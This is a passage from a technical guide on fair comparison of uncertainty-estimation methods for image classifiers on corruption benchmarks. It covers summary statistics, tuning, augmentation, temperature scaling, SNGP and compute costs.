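| Mean corruption error | 55.6 | 53.0 | B |

Method B is better in five of the six tests, and A has the better plain mean only because B fails on severe noise. B's median would be the same if its error on severe noise were 60% instead of 94%. A reader given only one summary would not see that A is the better choice when severe noise is expected and B is the better choice when it can be ruled out.

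Similarly, in the experiments of Mahfoozi and colleagues, SNGP had a better NLL than the plain network at severity 1 (0.921 against 0.946) but a worse one at severity 5 (1.747 against 1.718). Their averages over the five severities are nearly equal (1.283 and 1.285). The 95% confidence intervals overlap at both severities, so the apparent reversal may be due to chance.

### What different selections can support

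Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard collection partly to prevent researchers from picking favourable results. But researchers can still choose from 524,287 different selections of its nineteen corruption types, even before they choose severities. A method that is no better than its rival overall will probably be ahead in some of these selections, so a selection can mislead readers even if the researchers chose it for convenience.

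The quartiles and box plots in Ovadia and colleagues' paper describe results for their particular mix of 16 corruption types. The choice of quartile also matters, because the ECE ranking of dropout and deep ensembles reverses between the lower and upper quartiles.

Mahfoozi and colleagues averaged results over all 19 corruption types, separately for each severity. They call this standard practice and say that it separates the effect of severity from the peculiarities of individual corruptions. These averages show how methods respond to increasing damage, but a method could have the best average at every severity and still do badly on one corruption, such as fog.

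A much narrower test appears in the work of Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*. They proposed a method that switches randomly between activation functions, and tested it on CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise alone, at severities 1, 3 and 5. Two of their baselines were an ensemble of five networks and MC dropout with five passes:

| Severity | Accuracy, ensemble | Accuracy, dropout | NLL, ensemble | NLL, dropout | Brier, ensemble | Brier, dropout |
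|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.0% | 0.486 | 0.517 | 0.220 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 43.0% | 43.9% | 2.212 | 1.889 | 0.808 | 0.756 |
| 5 | 15.9% | 17.2% | 4.012 | 3.548 | 1.045 | 1.012 |

The ensemble was better on all three scores at severity 1, and dropout was better on all three at severities 3 and 5. This result is a counterexample to the claim that ensembles always do best under severe corruption, but it covers only one type of noise and includes no measure of variation between runs. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues suggest that switching off units during training makes a network less sensitive to heavy noise. If so, there is little reason to expect dropout to have the same advantage on fog or low contrast. At severity 5, both methods had worse NLLs and Brier scores than a forecast of 10% for every class, so neither provided useful probabilities.

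Other results cover only severity 5, including those from Zamyatin and colleagues in which ensembles did better than dropout on NLL and ECE. Such results are useful to someone who expects heavy damage but are of little use for judging mild damage, where Ovadia and colleagues found the methods' ECEs low and similar. They can therefore make the choice of method look more important than it would be for most photographs.

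Papers can use the same name for summaries they calculate differently. Mohammad (2026), in *CORE-STACK+*, reports an "mCE" of 58.7 for deep ensembles on ImageNet-C. This number is the plain average of the error rates for noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions, and the paper mentions no reference network. It is not comparable with an mCE that divides by AlexNet's errors. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) avoids this ambiguity by reporting both the plain mean error and mCE, with a formula for each and the source of its AlexNet figures.

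### Related corruptions and results by family

Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise all disturb individual pixels. A method that handles one well will often handle the others well, and a plain mean counts that same strength four times. In the example above, suppose we add shot noise and each method has the same errors on it as on Gaussian noise. The mCE of A rises from 55.6 to 56.1 and that of B from 53.0 to 58.3. A now has the lower mCE, although the shot noise results add no information about either method.

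*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) proposes a way to measure such relationships. The researchers train a network on images with one corruption and test it on another, then swap the two. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and is higher the more training on each corruption helps against the other. The paper recommends adding a corruption to a test collection only if it does not overlap with any already there. A follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), calls a collection unbalanced if one of its corruptions overlaps with the rest much more than another does. Both papers consider how well networks classify corrupted images, so two corruptions that overlap in this sense may still affect calibration differently.

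A simpler remedy is to average within each family, then weight the four families equally. This keeps all the data and stops a family from gaining weight just because it has more members. The adjustment is small for the 15 main types, because noise has three members and the other families have four each. It matters more for a selection with, for instance, four noises and one weather effect.

Reporting the family averages themselves also shows where a lead comes from. The table gives averages calculated from the corruption errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich list for two ordinary networks, relative to AlexNet's 100:

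| Network | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 84.3 | 86.5 | 72.0 | 84.0 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.7 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 84.7 |

VGG-19 has a better mCE than ResNet-18, mostly because it does better on weather and noise corruptions. The two networks are close on blur, and ResNet-18 is slightly ahead on digital corruptions.

The families are rough groups. Brightness counts as weather and contrast as digital, although both change how light or dark the pixels are. Papers also assign corruptions differently. Mahfoozi and colleagues put spatter under weather, while Mohammad puts it under digital. Mohammad also states that the test has 19 types but names only 18, leaving out Gaussian blur. Family averages from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers list the same members for each family.

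### Spread over corruptions and spread over runs

A ResNet-50 averages about 32% error on brightness changes and about 71% on Gaussian noise, so the corruptions differ in difficulty. Neither this gap nor the box plots in the 2019 comparison show how much retraining the network would change the results.

Measuring that requires several runs. Mahfoozi and colleagues averaged the 19 corruption types within each of five runs, which gave five values per severity. They then computed the mean of these values and a 95% confidence interval:

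$$\bar{L} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{5}}$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the five averages. The plain network's accuracy at severity 5 was 50.3% ± 0.8. Differences between corruptions do not widen this interval, because every run used the same 19 types.

The 95 scores of one run all come from the same trained network and from corrupted copies of the same photographs, so treating them as 95 independent repetitions would be a mistake. A standard error calculated from them could be small even if a second training run would reverse the ranking.

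The scores for individual corruptions are still useful for comparing methods in pairs. In the example with three corruptions, B's average error is 11 points lower than A's on brightness, 2 points lower on blur and 15 points higher on noise. Subtracting one method's error from the other's removes the general difficulty of each corruption and shows how consistently one method leads across the chosen types.

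### Different versions of the test files

Two studies can use the same corruption types, severities and formula and still test on different images. The released ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. Software that adds the noise in memory, just before the network processes the image, skips this compression. CIFAR-10-C comes as uncompressed pixel arrays, so this mainly affects ImageNet-C.

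JPEG compression can change a network's accuracy significantly, so *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats corrupted images from the released JPEG files and those generated in memory as separate tests. Its list of 38 corruption types includes 18 that appear twice, once in each form.

Image size also matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide separate editions for several sizes, including one for Inception networks, which take larger images than most. Noise is weaker when an image is shrunk after the noise is added rather than before, because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. Software versions also matter for researchers who generate their own images, since an update can change how a library resizes, blurs or compresses an image. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* warns that researchers use slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C,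 and states which one it followed.

The last step before the network is to rescale the pixel values, normally with the mean and standard deviation of the training images. Mahfoozi and colleagues point out that any mismatch in this step would add a shift of its own. Such a mismatch might explain a suspicious result in the Gaussian noise test of Sarhangzadeh and colleagues, where last-layer Laplace had an accuracy of 93.8% on clean images but only 28.3% at severity 1, while the deep ensemble still reached 85.0%. Last-layer Laplace keeps the hidden layers of an ordinary network, so its accuracy should be close to that of a single ensemble member. Checking the plain network's accuracy on the same files could help confirm or rule out a difference in image preparation.

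## Equal architecture, augmentation, tuning and recalibration

A fair comparison requires preparing both methods equally well and testing them on the same files. A researcher may give one network an advantage by training it on distorted images, searching longer for its settings, or correcting its confidence after training. Some of these advantages change the scores on corrupted images more than the choice of uncertainty method does.

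### Equal preparation and identical settings

Methods are prepared equally when they use the same training photographs, augmentation, validation images and criterion for choosing settings, and when they get a similar amount of tuning and the same opportunity for recalibration. The chosen settings may differ between methods.

Liu and colleagues trained SNGP on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many filters per layer. SNGP worked better with a learning rate of 0.04 (the learning rate controls the size of each weight update) and 250 passes through the data than with the network's original recipe of 0.1 and 200 passes. Using the original recipe for uniformity would have put SNGP at a disadvantage.

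The opposite mistake is to adjust the recipe for the new method only. Liu and colleagues do not state which recipe their plain networks used. If they used the original one, the baseline had a fifth less training than SNGP.

### Forced changes of architecture

Some methods cannot use the standard network as it is. SNGP normalises the hidden weights, MC dropout needs dropout layers, and the 2019 variational network had no batch normalisation and a different activation function. Any of these changes can affect the scores by itself.

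On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues tried spectral normalisation with an ordinary output layer. Accuracy hardly changed, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.032 to 0.079 on clean images and fell from 0.103 to 0.074 on corrupted ones. Normalisation probably lowered confidence on all images, which left the network underconfident on clean images and less overconfident on corrupted ones. Without this control, a reader would credit the whole improvement under corruption to the Gaussian process.

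The remedy is to make the same change to the baseline:

| Change that a method needs | Matching baseline |
|---|---|
| Dropout layers | The same network trained with dropout, but with dropout off at prediction |
| No batch normalisation, new activation function | A plain network with both changes |
| Spectral normalisation | A normalised network with an ordinary output layer |
| Extra width to make up for dropped units | Plain networks of both widths |

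The comparison should also keep the original baseline. Suppose a plain network has a Brier score of 0.40, removing batch normalisation worsens it to 0.46, and variational inference (VI) on the altered network lowers it to 0.42. VI improved the altered network, but a user would still be better off with the original.

Researchers sometimes also alter a competing method. In 2022, Liu and colleagues replaced the output layer of DUQ, another single-network method, because the original was hard to train with many classes. They renamed the modified version DUQ-GP, which makes clear that its scores are not those of the original method.

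### Augmentation that resembles the test

*Augmentation* means training on altered copies of the images. Mirroring and cropping don't resemble the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but other kinds of augmentation can. Training on speckle noise would prepare a network well for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, even though the collection's rules allow it. The network's score would then partly measure how it handles familiar kinds of corruption.

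*AugMix* blends several randomly distorted copies of each training image. The 2022 SNGP study tested it on both CIFAR datasets, with these results on corrupted images:

| Model | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 79.0% | 0.153 | 55.0% | 0.258 |
| Plain network with AugMix | 87.5% | 0.035 | 66.4% | 0.131 |
| SNGP | 79.3% | 0.099 | 55.3% | 0.060 |
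| SNGP with AugMix | 87.1% | 0.026 | 66.4% | 0.064 |
| Ensemble of ten, no AugMix | 80.4% | 0.092 | 57.6% | 0.146 |

On CIFAR-10, AugMix reduced the plain network's ECE by 77%, while an ensemble of ten networks reduced it by 40%. AugMix also raised accuracy by 8.5 points on corrupted images but by only 0.8 points on clean ones. Liu and colleagues say that the corrupted CIFAR images lie close to the augmented training images. The benefit could be smaller on corruptions that look less like AugMix's distortions.

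Augmentation also reduced SNGP's advantage in ECE over the plain network, from 0.054 to 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.198 to 0.067 on CIFAR-100. The table has no results for an ensemble trained with AugMix, so it cannot show whether the ensemble's advantage would shrink as well.

Every method in a comparison should therefore use the same augmentation, and ideally the researchers also report results without it. Comparing the plain network with and without augmentation on each corruption type helps show which test corruptions overlap with the augmentation. If accuracy rises sharply on all four types of noise but not at all on fog, the noise results provide little evidence about how the methods handle unfamiliar damage.

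#### Combining augmentation with ensembles

Using the same augmentation for every method can still favor one of them. *Mixup* trains a network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% frog and 30% cat has a target of 0.7 for "frog" and 0.3 for "cat". This makes the network less confident, and averaging several such networks lowers confidence further.

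Suppose a network trained with mixup has an accuracy of 80% and an average confidence of 0.78. An ensemble of such networks might have an accuracy of 83% and an average confidence of 0.74. The ensemble is more accurate, but it is underconfident by 0.09, compared with 0.02 for the single network. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2021), by Rahaman and Thiery, studied networks trained on small datasets and found that combining ensembles with mixup can worsen calibration.

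Other combinations can have the same problem. On clean CIFAR-100 images, SNGP had an ECE of 0.030 and MC dropout 0.031, but SNGP with dropout had 0.128. Liu and colleagues describe the combination as better on all measures, but their table doesn't support this. The likely cause is that both methods lower confidence and together lower it too much, though ECE can't confirm this because it doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. Lower confidence can help at severity 5, where most networks are overconfident, so a combination may look poorly calibrated on clean images and well calibrated on badly corrupted ones.

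### Tuning effort

A method that gets more tuning attempts is more likely to score well. If a researcher draws settings at random, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts is among the best 5% of all settings is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. Giving each method the same number of attempts is a reasonable starting point, although a method with many sensitive settings may need more.

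Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) introduced Google's library of uncertainty methods in *Uncertainty Baselines*. They note that researchers who re-examine published comparisons often find that a simpler baseline works best, which they blame on flawed protocols and insufficient tuning. For their own benchmark on retinal photographs, they ran a broad search of 50 trials and then a narrower one of 50 more. They chose the settings with the best validation score and retrained on the combined training and validation images. For CIFAR and ImageNet, they refer readers to each method's own paper for its tuning, so two scores on the same leaderboard may reflect very different amounts of tuning.

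Ensembles raise a further question, because a researcher can tune either a single member or the whole ensemble. Most tune one network and reuse its settings. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, examined what this costs. For common losses, including the logarithmic loss,

$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average member loss} - \text{ambiguity}$$

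The ambiguity is never negative, and it is larger when the members disagree more. In the earlier example with three members and a foggy image of a frog, the average member loss was 0.69 and the ensemble loss was 0.51, so the ambiguity was 0.18. Settings that make each member slightly worse can still improve the ensemble if they increase disagreement enough, but tuning a single network cannot reveal them.

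Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared individual and joint tuning on image, graph, tabular and text data. Joint tuning generally matched or outperformed individual tuning. The benefit was clearest for temperature scaling and for early stopping, which ends training once the validation score stops improving. It was less consistent for weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Joint early stopping adds little work when the members train in parallel. Tuning weight decay jointly takes a lot of compute, since trying five values for an ensemble of ten requires training 50 networks. A comparison with a fixed tuning budget should state whether one attempt means training one network or one ensemble.

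### Keeping test images out of tuning

Tuning on the corrupted test images fits a method to corruptions that are supposed to be new to it. If a researcher tries several dropout rates and keeps the one with the best NLL at severity 5, that rate suits the test set's particular mixture of noise, blur and fog. A user whose camera produces other kinds of damage cannot expect the same result.

Tuning on the clean versions of the test photographs is a milder form of the same problem. A network chosen because it happens to do well on these photographs will probably also do well on their slightly blurred copies. If 50 settings all had a true accuracy of 80% and their measured accuracies differed only by independent chance errors, the best would look about 0.9 percentage points better than it is. The actual bias is usually smaller because different networks tend to fail on the same photographs, but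 differences between methods can also be smaller than one point.

ImageNet needs particular care because ImageNet-C is made from the ImageNet validation images. Settings chosen on that validation set are therefore chosen on clean copies of the test images.

The four extra corruption types, although meant for validation, do not solve this, because the finished files show the same photographs as the main test. A researcher can instead apply the corruption code to photographs from the training set. For CIFAR-10, a suitable division would be:

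| Photographs | Use |
|---|---|
| 45,000 from the training set | Training |
| 5,000 others from the training set, clean | Choosing settings, fitting temperatures and SNGP's variance scale |
| The same 5,000 with the extra corruption types | Choosing settings for robustness, if every method may do so |
| 10,000 from the test set, clean and corrupted | Final test only |

Retraining on all 50,000 photographs after choosing the settings makes better use of the data, but leaves none held out for fitting a temperature. A large network is far more accurate and confident on photographs it trained on, so a temperature fitted on those would be too low.

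Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, get around this by splitting the test set randomly into halves, fitting the temperature on each half and computing the scores on the other. They average the results over five random splits. With CIFAR-10-C, the split must be by photograph, so that all corrupted versions of a photograph are in the same half.

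### Temperature scaling and the ensemble's confidence

*Temperature scaling* divides a trained network's raw outputs by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p(x; T) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{z(x)}{T}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.67 at $T = 1$ and 0.51 at $T = 2$. The usual choice is the temperature with the lowest NLL on held-out images:

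$$T^* = \underset{T > 0}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{n \in \text{held-out}} -\ln p(x_n; T)_{y_n}$$

The network needs no further training. After one pass over the held-out images, the software can try many temperatures on the stored raw outputs in seconds.

An ensemble changes confidence without any such fitting. One way to measure the change is through entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is higher for more evenly spread probabilities. As Fredsgaard and Schmidt describe, the members' disagreement on an image is

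$$D = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the ensemble's predictive distribution and $p_m$ that of member $m$. This difference is never negative. For the foggy frog, the members have an average entropy of 0.67 and the ensemble has 0.87, so $D$ is about 0.21 before rounding. Averaging spreads out the probabilities, much as a temperature above 1 would.

If single networks are overconfident, part of an ensemble's lower ECE may simply come from this reduction in confidence. A temperature could give a single network the same benefit. The 2019 results of Ovadia and colleagues allow a rough estimate. The table shows how much of the distance between the plain network's score and the ensemble's temperature scaling covered:

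| Score on corrupted images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, median | 87% | 43% |
| ECE, upper quartile | 61% | 32% |
| NLL, median | 53% | 16% |
| Brier score, median | 26% | 11% |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling gave a single network most of the ensemble's advantage in median ECE but only a quarter of its advantage in Brier score. The rest of the Brier score advantage must come from better resolution or from correcting confidence errors that a single temperature cannot fix. An ensemble's lead in ECE over an unscaled network is therefore weak evidence in its favor, and a lead in Brier score is much stronger evidence.

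#### How to scale an ensemble

Scaling each member separately and then averaging can make an ensemble underconfident. If every member has an accuracy of 80% and an average confidence of 0.80, the ensemble might have an accuracy of 82% and a confidence of 0.76. It is better to choose one temperature by the NLL of the ensemble's averaged prediction:

$$\bar{p}(x; T) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\left(\frac{z_m(x)}{T}\right)$$

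Scaling before averaging can occasionally change the predicted class. Applying a temperature to the averaged probabilities avoids this. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that the two versions performed about equally well. MC dropout and VI can use the same procedure, with random draws in place of members.

### The case for comparing methods after recalibration

Ashukha and colleagues argue for comparing log-likelihoods only at each method's best temperature, and call this score the *calibrated log-likelihood*. A method's default temperature is a by-product of training and is easy to correct, so a difference that disappears after the correction is not a good reason to adopt a more complicated method.

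Their ImageNet experiments show that this can reverse a ranking. They combined deep ensembles with test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over randomly altered copies of each test image. Adding augmentation worsened the ensembles' log-likelihood before scaling but improved it after scaling.

The correction also weakened the case for several Bayesian methods. Once all had suitable temperatures, plain networks matched VI, dropout and a Laplace approximation in most cases across three types of residual network. Deep ensembles did much better. Most of the alternatives needed dozens of random draws or saved networks to match an ensemble of a few independently trained networks.

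#### The problem of strong shift

Ashukha and colleagues tested only images like those in training. The main objection to applying their argument to corrupted images is that a temperature fitted on clean images may be far too low for corrupted ones, a problem seen in the 2019 comparison.

Consider a classifier with two classes whose raw outputs always differ by 4 on clean images, which gives a confidence of 0.98. If its accuracy is 95%, a temperature of 1.36 lowers its confidence to match. Suppose that fog reduces the difference to 3 and the accuracy to 70%. The unscaled confidence is then 0.95, and the temperature fitted on clean images lowers it only to 0.90. Matching the 70% accuracy would require a temperature of about 3.5.

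An ensemble has an advantage here that a fixed temperature cannot reproduce, because disagreement between its members tends to lower confidence most on the images where overconfidence is greatest. The 2019 results fit this explanation, since the unscaled ensemble had a much lower ECE than the scaled plain network at the upper quartile on corrupted CIFAR-10.

This is a good reason not to rely on scaled scores from clean data alone, but it does not justify scaling only some of the methods. Scaling could hurt the ensemble under corruption. If the ensemble is underconfident on clean images, its fitted temperature will be below 1, which raises its confidence on corrupted images too.

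A comparison can address both concerns by reporting three versions of each proper score. Unscaled scores show how the methods perform as trained. Scores with a temperature fitted on clean held-out images show what a user can achieve without knowing the corruption in advance. Scores with the best temperature for each corruption and severity, fitted on separate photographs, show how much of the difference between methods remains after temperature scaling. The last version is useful only for diagnosis, since it requires labelled examples of the same corruption.

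### SNGP on corrupted CIFAR-10

SNGP's published results show how recalibration can affect the interpretation of an experiment. Liu and colleagues tested each of its two components separately, using a Wide ResNet, ten passes for dropout and ten members for the ensemble. They averaged all results over ten seeds. The table compares the original study of 2020 with the longer one of 2022, both on corrupted images:

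| Model | ECE, 2020 | ECE, 2022 | NLL, 2020 | NLL, 2022 | Accuracy, 2020 | Accuracy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.153 | 0.153 | 1.059 | 1.042 | 72.9% | 79.0% |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.178 | 0.150 | 1.306 | 1.019 | 72.5% | 79.1% |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.175 | 0.100 | 1.380 | 0.761 | 71.7% | 79.1% |
| SNGP (both) | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.935 | 0.745 | 74.6% | 79.3% |
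| MC dropout | 0.116 | 0.099 | 1.152 | 0.829 | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.815 | 0.768 | 77.9% | 80.4% |

In the 2020 results, spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process layer each made calibration worse alone, and only the combination improved it. This fits the theory that the output layer can measure distance from the training data only if the hidden layers preserve it. In the 2022 results, the Gaussian process layer alone produced almost all of the improvement, and adding spectral normalisation lowered ECE by only another 0.001.

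A likely reason for the change is how the 2022 study set SNGP's variance. The variance's scale factor, called the *kernel amplitude*, is missing from the 2020 list of settings. In 2022, Liu and colleagues chose the amplitude using the NLL on held-out images and explained that it works much like a temperature. They refitted it for different versions of the model, and on CIFAR-10 it was 20 for SNGP, 30 for an ensemble of SNGP networks and 7.5 with AugMix.

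Something in the training or the test besides the amplitude must have changed between the studies. The plain network has no amplitude, yet its accuracy on corrupted images was six points higher in 2022, while its accuracy on clean images was almost the same.

#### Were the baselines recalibrated?

The 2022 study describes no temperature scaling for the plain network, the normalised network, dropout or the deep ensemble, and it lists fitted values only for SNGP's two main settings. Apparently, then, only the models with a Gaussian process layer had a fitted correction to their confidence.

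The results look much like the effect of such a correction. SNGP's accuracy was within 0.3 points of the plain network's, while its NLL was 0.30 lower and its ECE 35% lower. In the 2019 comparison, temperature scaling alone reduced the plain network's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 by more than 35%, even at the upper quartile. That network was smaller and the corruptions were slightly different, so the reduction may not be the same size here.

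There is some evidence that the Gaussian process layer does more than rescale confidence. Liu and colleagues also measured the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image receives higher confidence than a random photograph of a house number. It was 0.946 for the plain network and 0.960 for SNGP. The amplitude generally had little effect on this kind of test, so the improvement probably comes from the variances of individual images. But better detection of unknown classes does not imply better calibration on corrupted images.

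Two additional controls would settle whether SNGP's advantage on corrupted images comes from its sensitivity to distance. The first gives every baseline a temperature fitted on the same held-out images as SNGP's amplitude. The second replaces the variance SNGP computes for each image with a constant fitted on those held-out images, which turns its correction into ordinary temperature scaling. If SNGP still had a better NLL and Brier score than both controls, the advantage would be due to its sensitivity to distance.

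The complete SNGP procedure lowers ECE from 0.153 to 0.099 relative to an uncorrected network, but this doesn't establish that distance awareness is the reason, because SNGP also includes a fitted correction. The deep ensemble has a similar ECE, 0.092, without such a correction. It also had none on corrupted CIFAR-100, where SNGP had a better NLL (1.919 against 2.078) although the ensemble was more accurate (57.6% against 55.3%). A fitted temperature might be enough to put the ensemble ahead on NLL.

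## Equal training cost, inference cost and memory

Two methods with the same augmentation, tuning and recalibration can still differ tenfold in the compute or memory they use. Researchers often try to account for this by comparing methods "at matched compute". But the phrase can mean equal training compute, equal inference compute or equal memory, and two methods that match on one of these usually differ on another.

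### Five kinds of cost

- **Training cost** is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train everything the method uses.
- **Inference cost** is the number of operations needed to predict one image.
- **Parameters** are the numbers that the user has to store.
- **Peak memory** is the most that a processor must hold at any moment. It includes the signals passing between layers as well as the weights.
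- **Delay** is the time from the arrival of an image to its prediction.

Two networks with the same number of parameters can need different numbers of operations. A convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions in the image, while the last layer of a classifier uses each weight once. In a ResNet-50, the last layer has 8% of the weights but accounts for only about 0.05% of the roughly 4 billion multiplications in a forward pass.

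Peak memory and delay also depend on how the software runs the method. A single processor can run ten ensemble members one after another, which takes ten times as long as running one network but keeps only one in memory at a time. Ten processors can run the members together with hardly any extra delay. Both approaches use the same number of operations. BatchEnsemble stores few extra weights, but it copies each image for every member, so the activations take up several times as much memory.

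### What the methods cost

The table uses three units: $T$ for training one ordinary network, $F$ for running one image through it once, and $P$ for its number of weights.

| Method | Training | Prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, with or without temperature scaling | $1T$ | $1F$ | $1P$ |
| SNGP | About $1T$ | About $1F$ | Slightly over $1P$ |
| Last-layer dropout, 128 draws | $1T$ | Slightly over $1F$ | $1P$ |
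| MC dropout, 128 passes | $1T$ | $128F$ | $1P$ |
| Mean-field VI, 128 draws | $1T$ to $2T$ | $128F$ | $2P$ |
| Deep ensemble, 10 members | $10T$ | $10F$ | $10P$ |
| MultiSWA, 10 networks | $10T$ | $10F$ | $10P$ |
| MultiSWAG, 10 networks, 20 draws each | $10T$ | $200F$ | About $220P$ with 20 snapshots per network |

These figures are approximate. Flipout, for example, multiplies each layer's input by two matrices instead of one during training. SNGP's variance calculation adds only about a million multiplications per image with 1,024 random features, which is negligible by comparison. But SNGP trains on CIFAR-10 for 250 passes through the data instead of 200, which raises its training cost to about $1.25T$.

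Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 comparison includes a table that gives dropout, VI and ensembles the same formula for computation, $mk$, where $m$ is the computation the full model requires and $k$ is the number of repetitions. However, $k$ was 128 for dropout and VI on images, and 10 for ensembles. Dropout also needs only one trained network, however many passes the user runs.

#### Converting between training and prediction

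A training step takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass because it also includes computing gradients. Training a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images therefore takes about 350 million $F$.

At this rate, training a ten-member ensemble takes about 3.1 billion $F$ more compute than training a network with MC dropout, but the ensemble uses $118F$ less per image if dropout uses 128 passes. The ensemble therefore uses less compute overall after about 26 million predictions. If dropout uses only ten passes, both methods use $10F$ per image, so the ensemble always uses more compute overall.

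Testing can take more compute than training. The 15 main corruption types of ImageNet-C contain 3.75 million images, so running dropout 128 times on each takes 480 million forward passes. This is about $1.4T$, where $T$ is the compute used to train the network.

#### The cost of searching for settings

A method's training cost can also include a search for good settings. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues, in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed *hyper-deep ensembles*, whose members differ in their settings as well as their random starts. The procedure has four steps:

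1. Train 100 networks with randomly chosen settings.
2. Select up to $K$ of them that work well together on held-out images.
3. Retrain each selected setting from $K$ new random starts.
4. Select the final $K$ members from the retrained networks.

For four members, this takes up to 116 trainings. In the experiments, the ordinary deep ensemble used the best setting from the same search, so it needed about 104 trainings. A user who already knows good settings can train an ordinary ensemble for $4T$.

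Both ensembles use $4F$ of compute per prediction. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the hyper-deep ensemble of ResNet-20 networks had an NLL of 0.925, compared with 0.971 for the ordinary ensemble. This comparison is fair for someone who cares only about compute at prediction time, or who would run the hyperparameter search anyway.

### The best method depends on the budget

The 2019 study can support different choices, depending on which cost is limited. The table shows the method with the best median Brier score on corrupted CIFAR-10 under each limit:

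| Limit | Best method | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Training, $1T$ | MC dropout | 0.349 |
| Storage, $1P$ | MC dropout | 0.349 |
| Prediction, $1F$ | Temperature scaling | 0.392 |
| Training $10T$ and prediction $10F$ | Deep ensemble | 0.299 |

Among these methods, dropout is the best choice for someone who can train only one network but has plenty of time for each prediction. If training ten networks is feasible, the ensemble is the best choice, and it also needs far fewer passes than the tested version of dropout. On ImageNet, however, a temperature-scaled network is a better choice than dropout at $1T$, because it had a better Brier score and needs only one pass.

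Wilson and Izmailov fixed the training budget instead. They trained ten networks for each of three methods and followed the 2019 test on corrupted CIFAR-10, but left out the frost corruption because they had trouble generating it. MultiSWAG had the best NLL, especially under severe corruption, where it also had the best ECE. MultiSWA had a better NLL than the deep ensemble.

MultiSWAG averaged 200 networks for each image while the other two methods averaged ten, so its lead required much more computation at prediction time, as Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge. MultiSWA matches the ensemble in training computation, prediction computation and storage, so its lead is better evidence of an improvement with equal resources. Wilson and Izmailov also note that methods exploring a single basin may be preferable to ensembles when computation is considered.

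### Why extra members help less and less

The ambiguity is the amount by which an ensemble beats its members' average score. For the Brier score, it equals the variance of the members' predictions, summed over the classes. In the earlier example of a foggy frog, the three members' Brier scores average 0.432 and the ensemble scores 0.269, so the summed variance is 0.163.

If the members come from independent trainings, this leads to a simple rule for the expected score of an ensemble with $M$ members:

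$$B(M) = B(1) - V\Big(1 - \frac{1}{M}\Big)$$

Here $B(1)$ is the expected score of one network, and $V$ is the variance over all networks the same training procedure could produce, averaged over images. Two members give half of the possible improvement, five give 80%, ten give 90% and fifty give 98%. This agrees with the 2019 finding that five members provide most of the benefit.

The same rule applies to independent dropout passes and independent draws from a variational posterior, but $B(1)$ and $V$ differ between methods. More draws bring each method closer to its own limit. If dropout's limit is worse than the score of a three-member ensemble, no number of passes will match that score.

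### Ensembles against one larger network

If an ensemble's lead comes only from its size, a single network of the same total size should do as well.

#### The double-width test

The double-width networks in the 2019 study did no better than the originals under medium to severe corruption, but they used only about $4T$ and $4F$ of compute. A comparison at equal compute would need an ensemble of four.

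Under the rule for the Brier score, four members should achieve 75% of the possible improvement and ten should achieve 90%, so four provide about five sixths of the improvement from ten. On corrupted CIFAR-10, this would give the four-member ensemble a Brier score of about 0.32, compared with 0.425 for one network. Widening the network brought no such improvement, so the ensemble would probably have won at equal cost too, at least against a ResNet-20 enlarged this way.

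#### A large network with the same score

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* gives the best evidence for the objection. It compares an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected by the same procedure as CIFAR-10.

The ensemble and the large network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images. The correlation between their per-image improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as the correlation between two ensembles, or two single networks, with matching scores.

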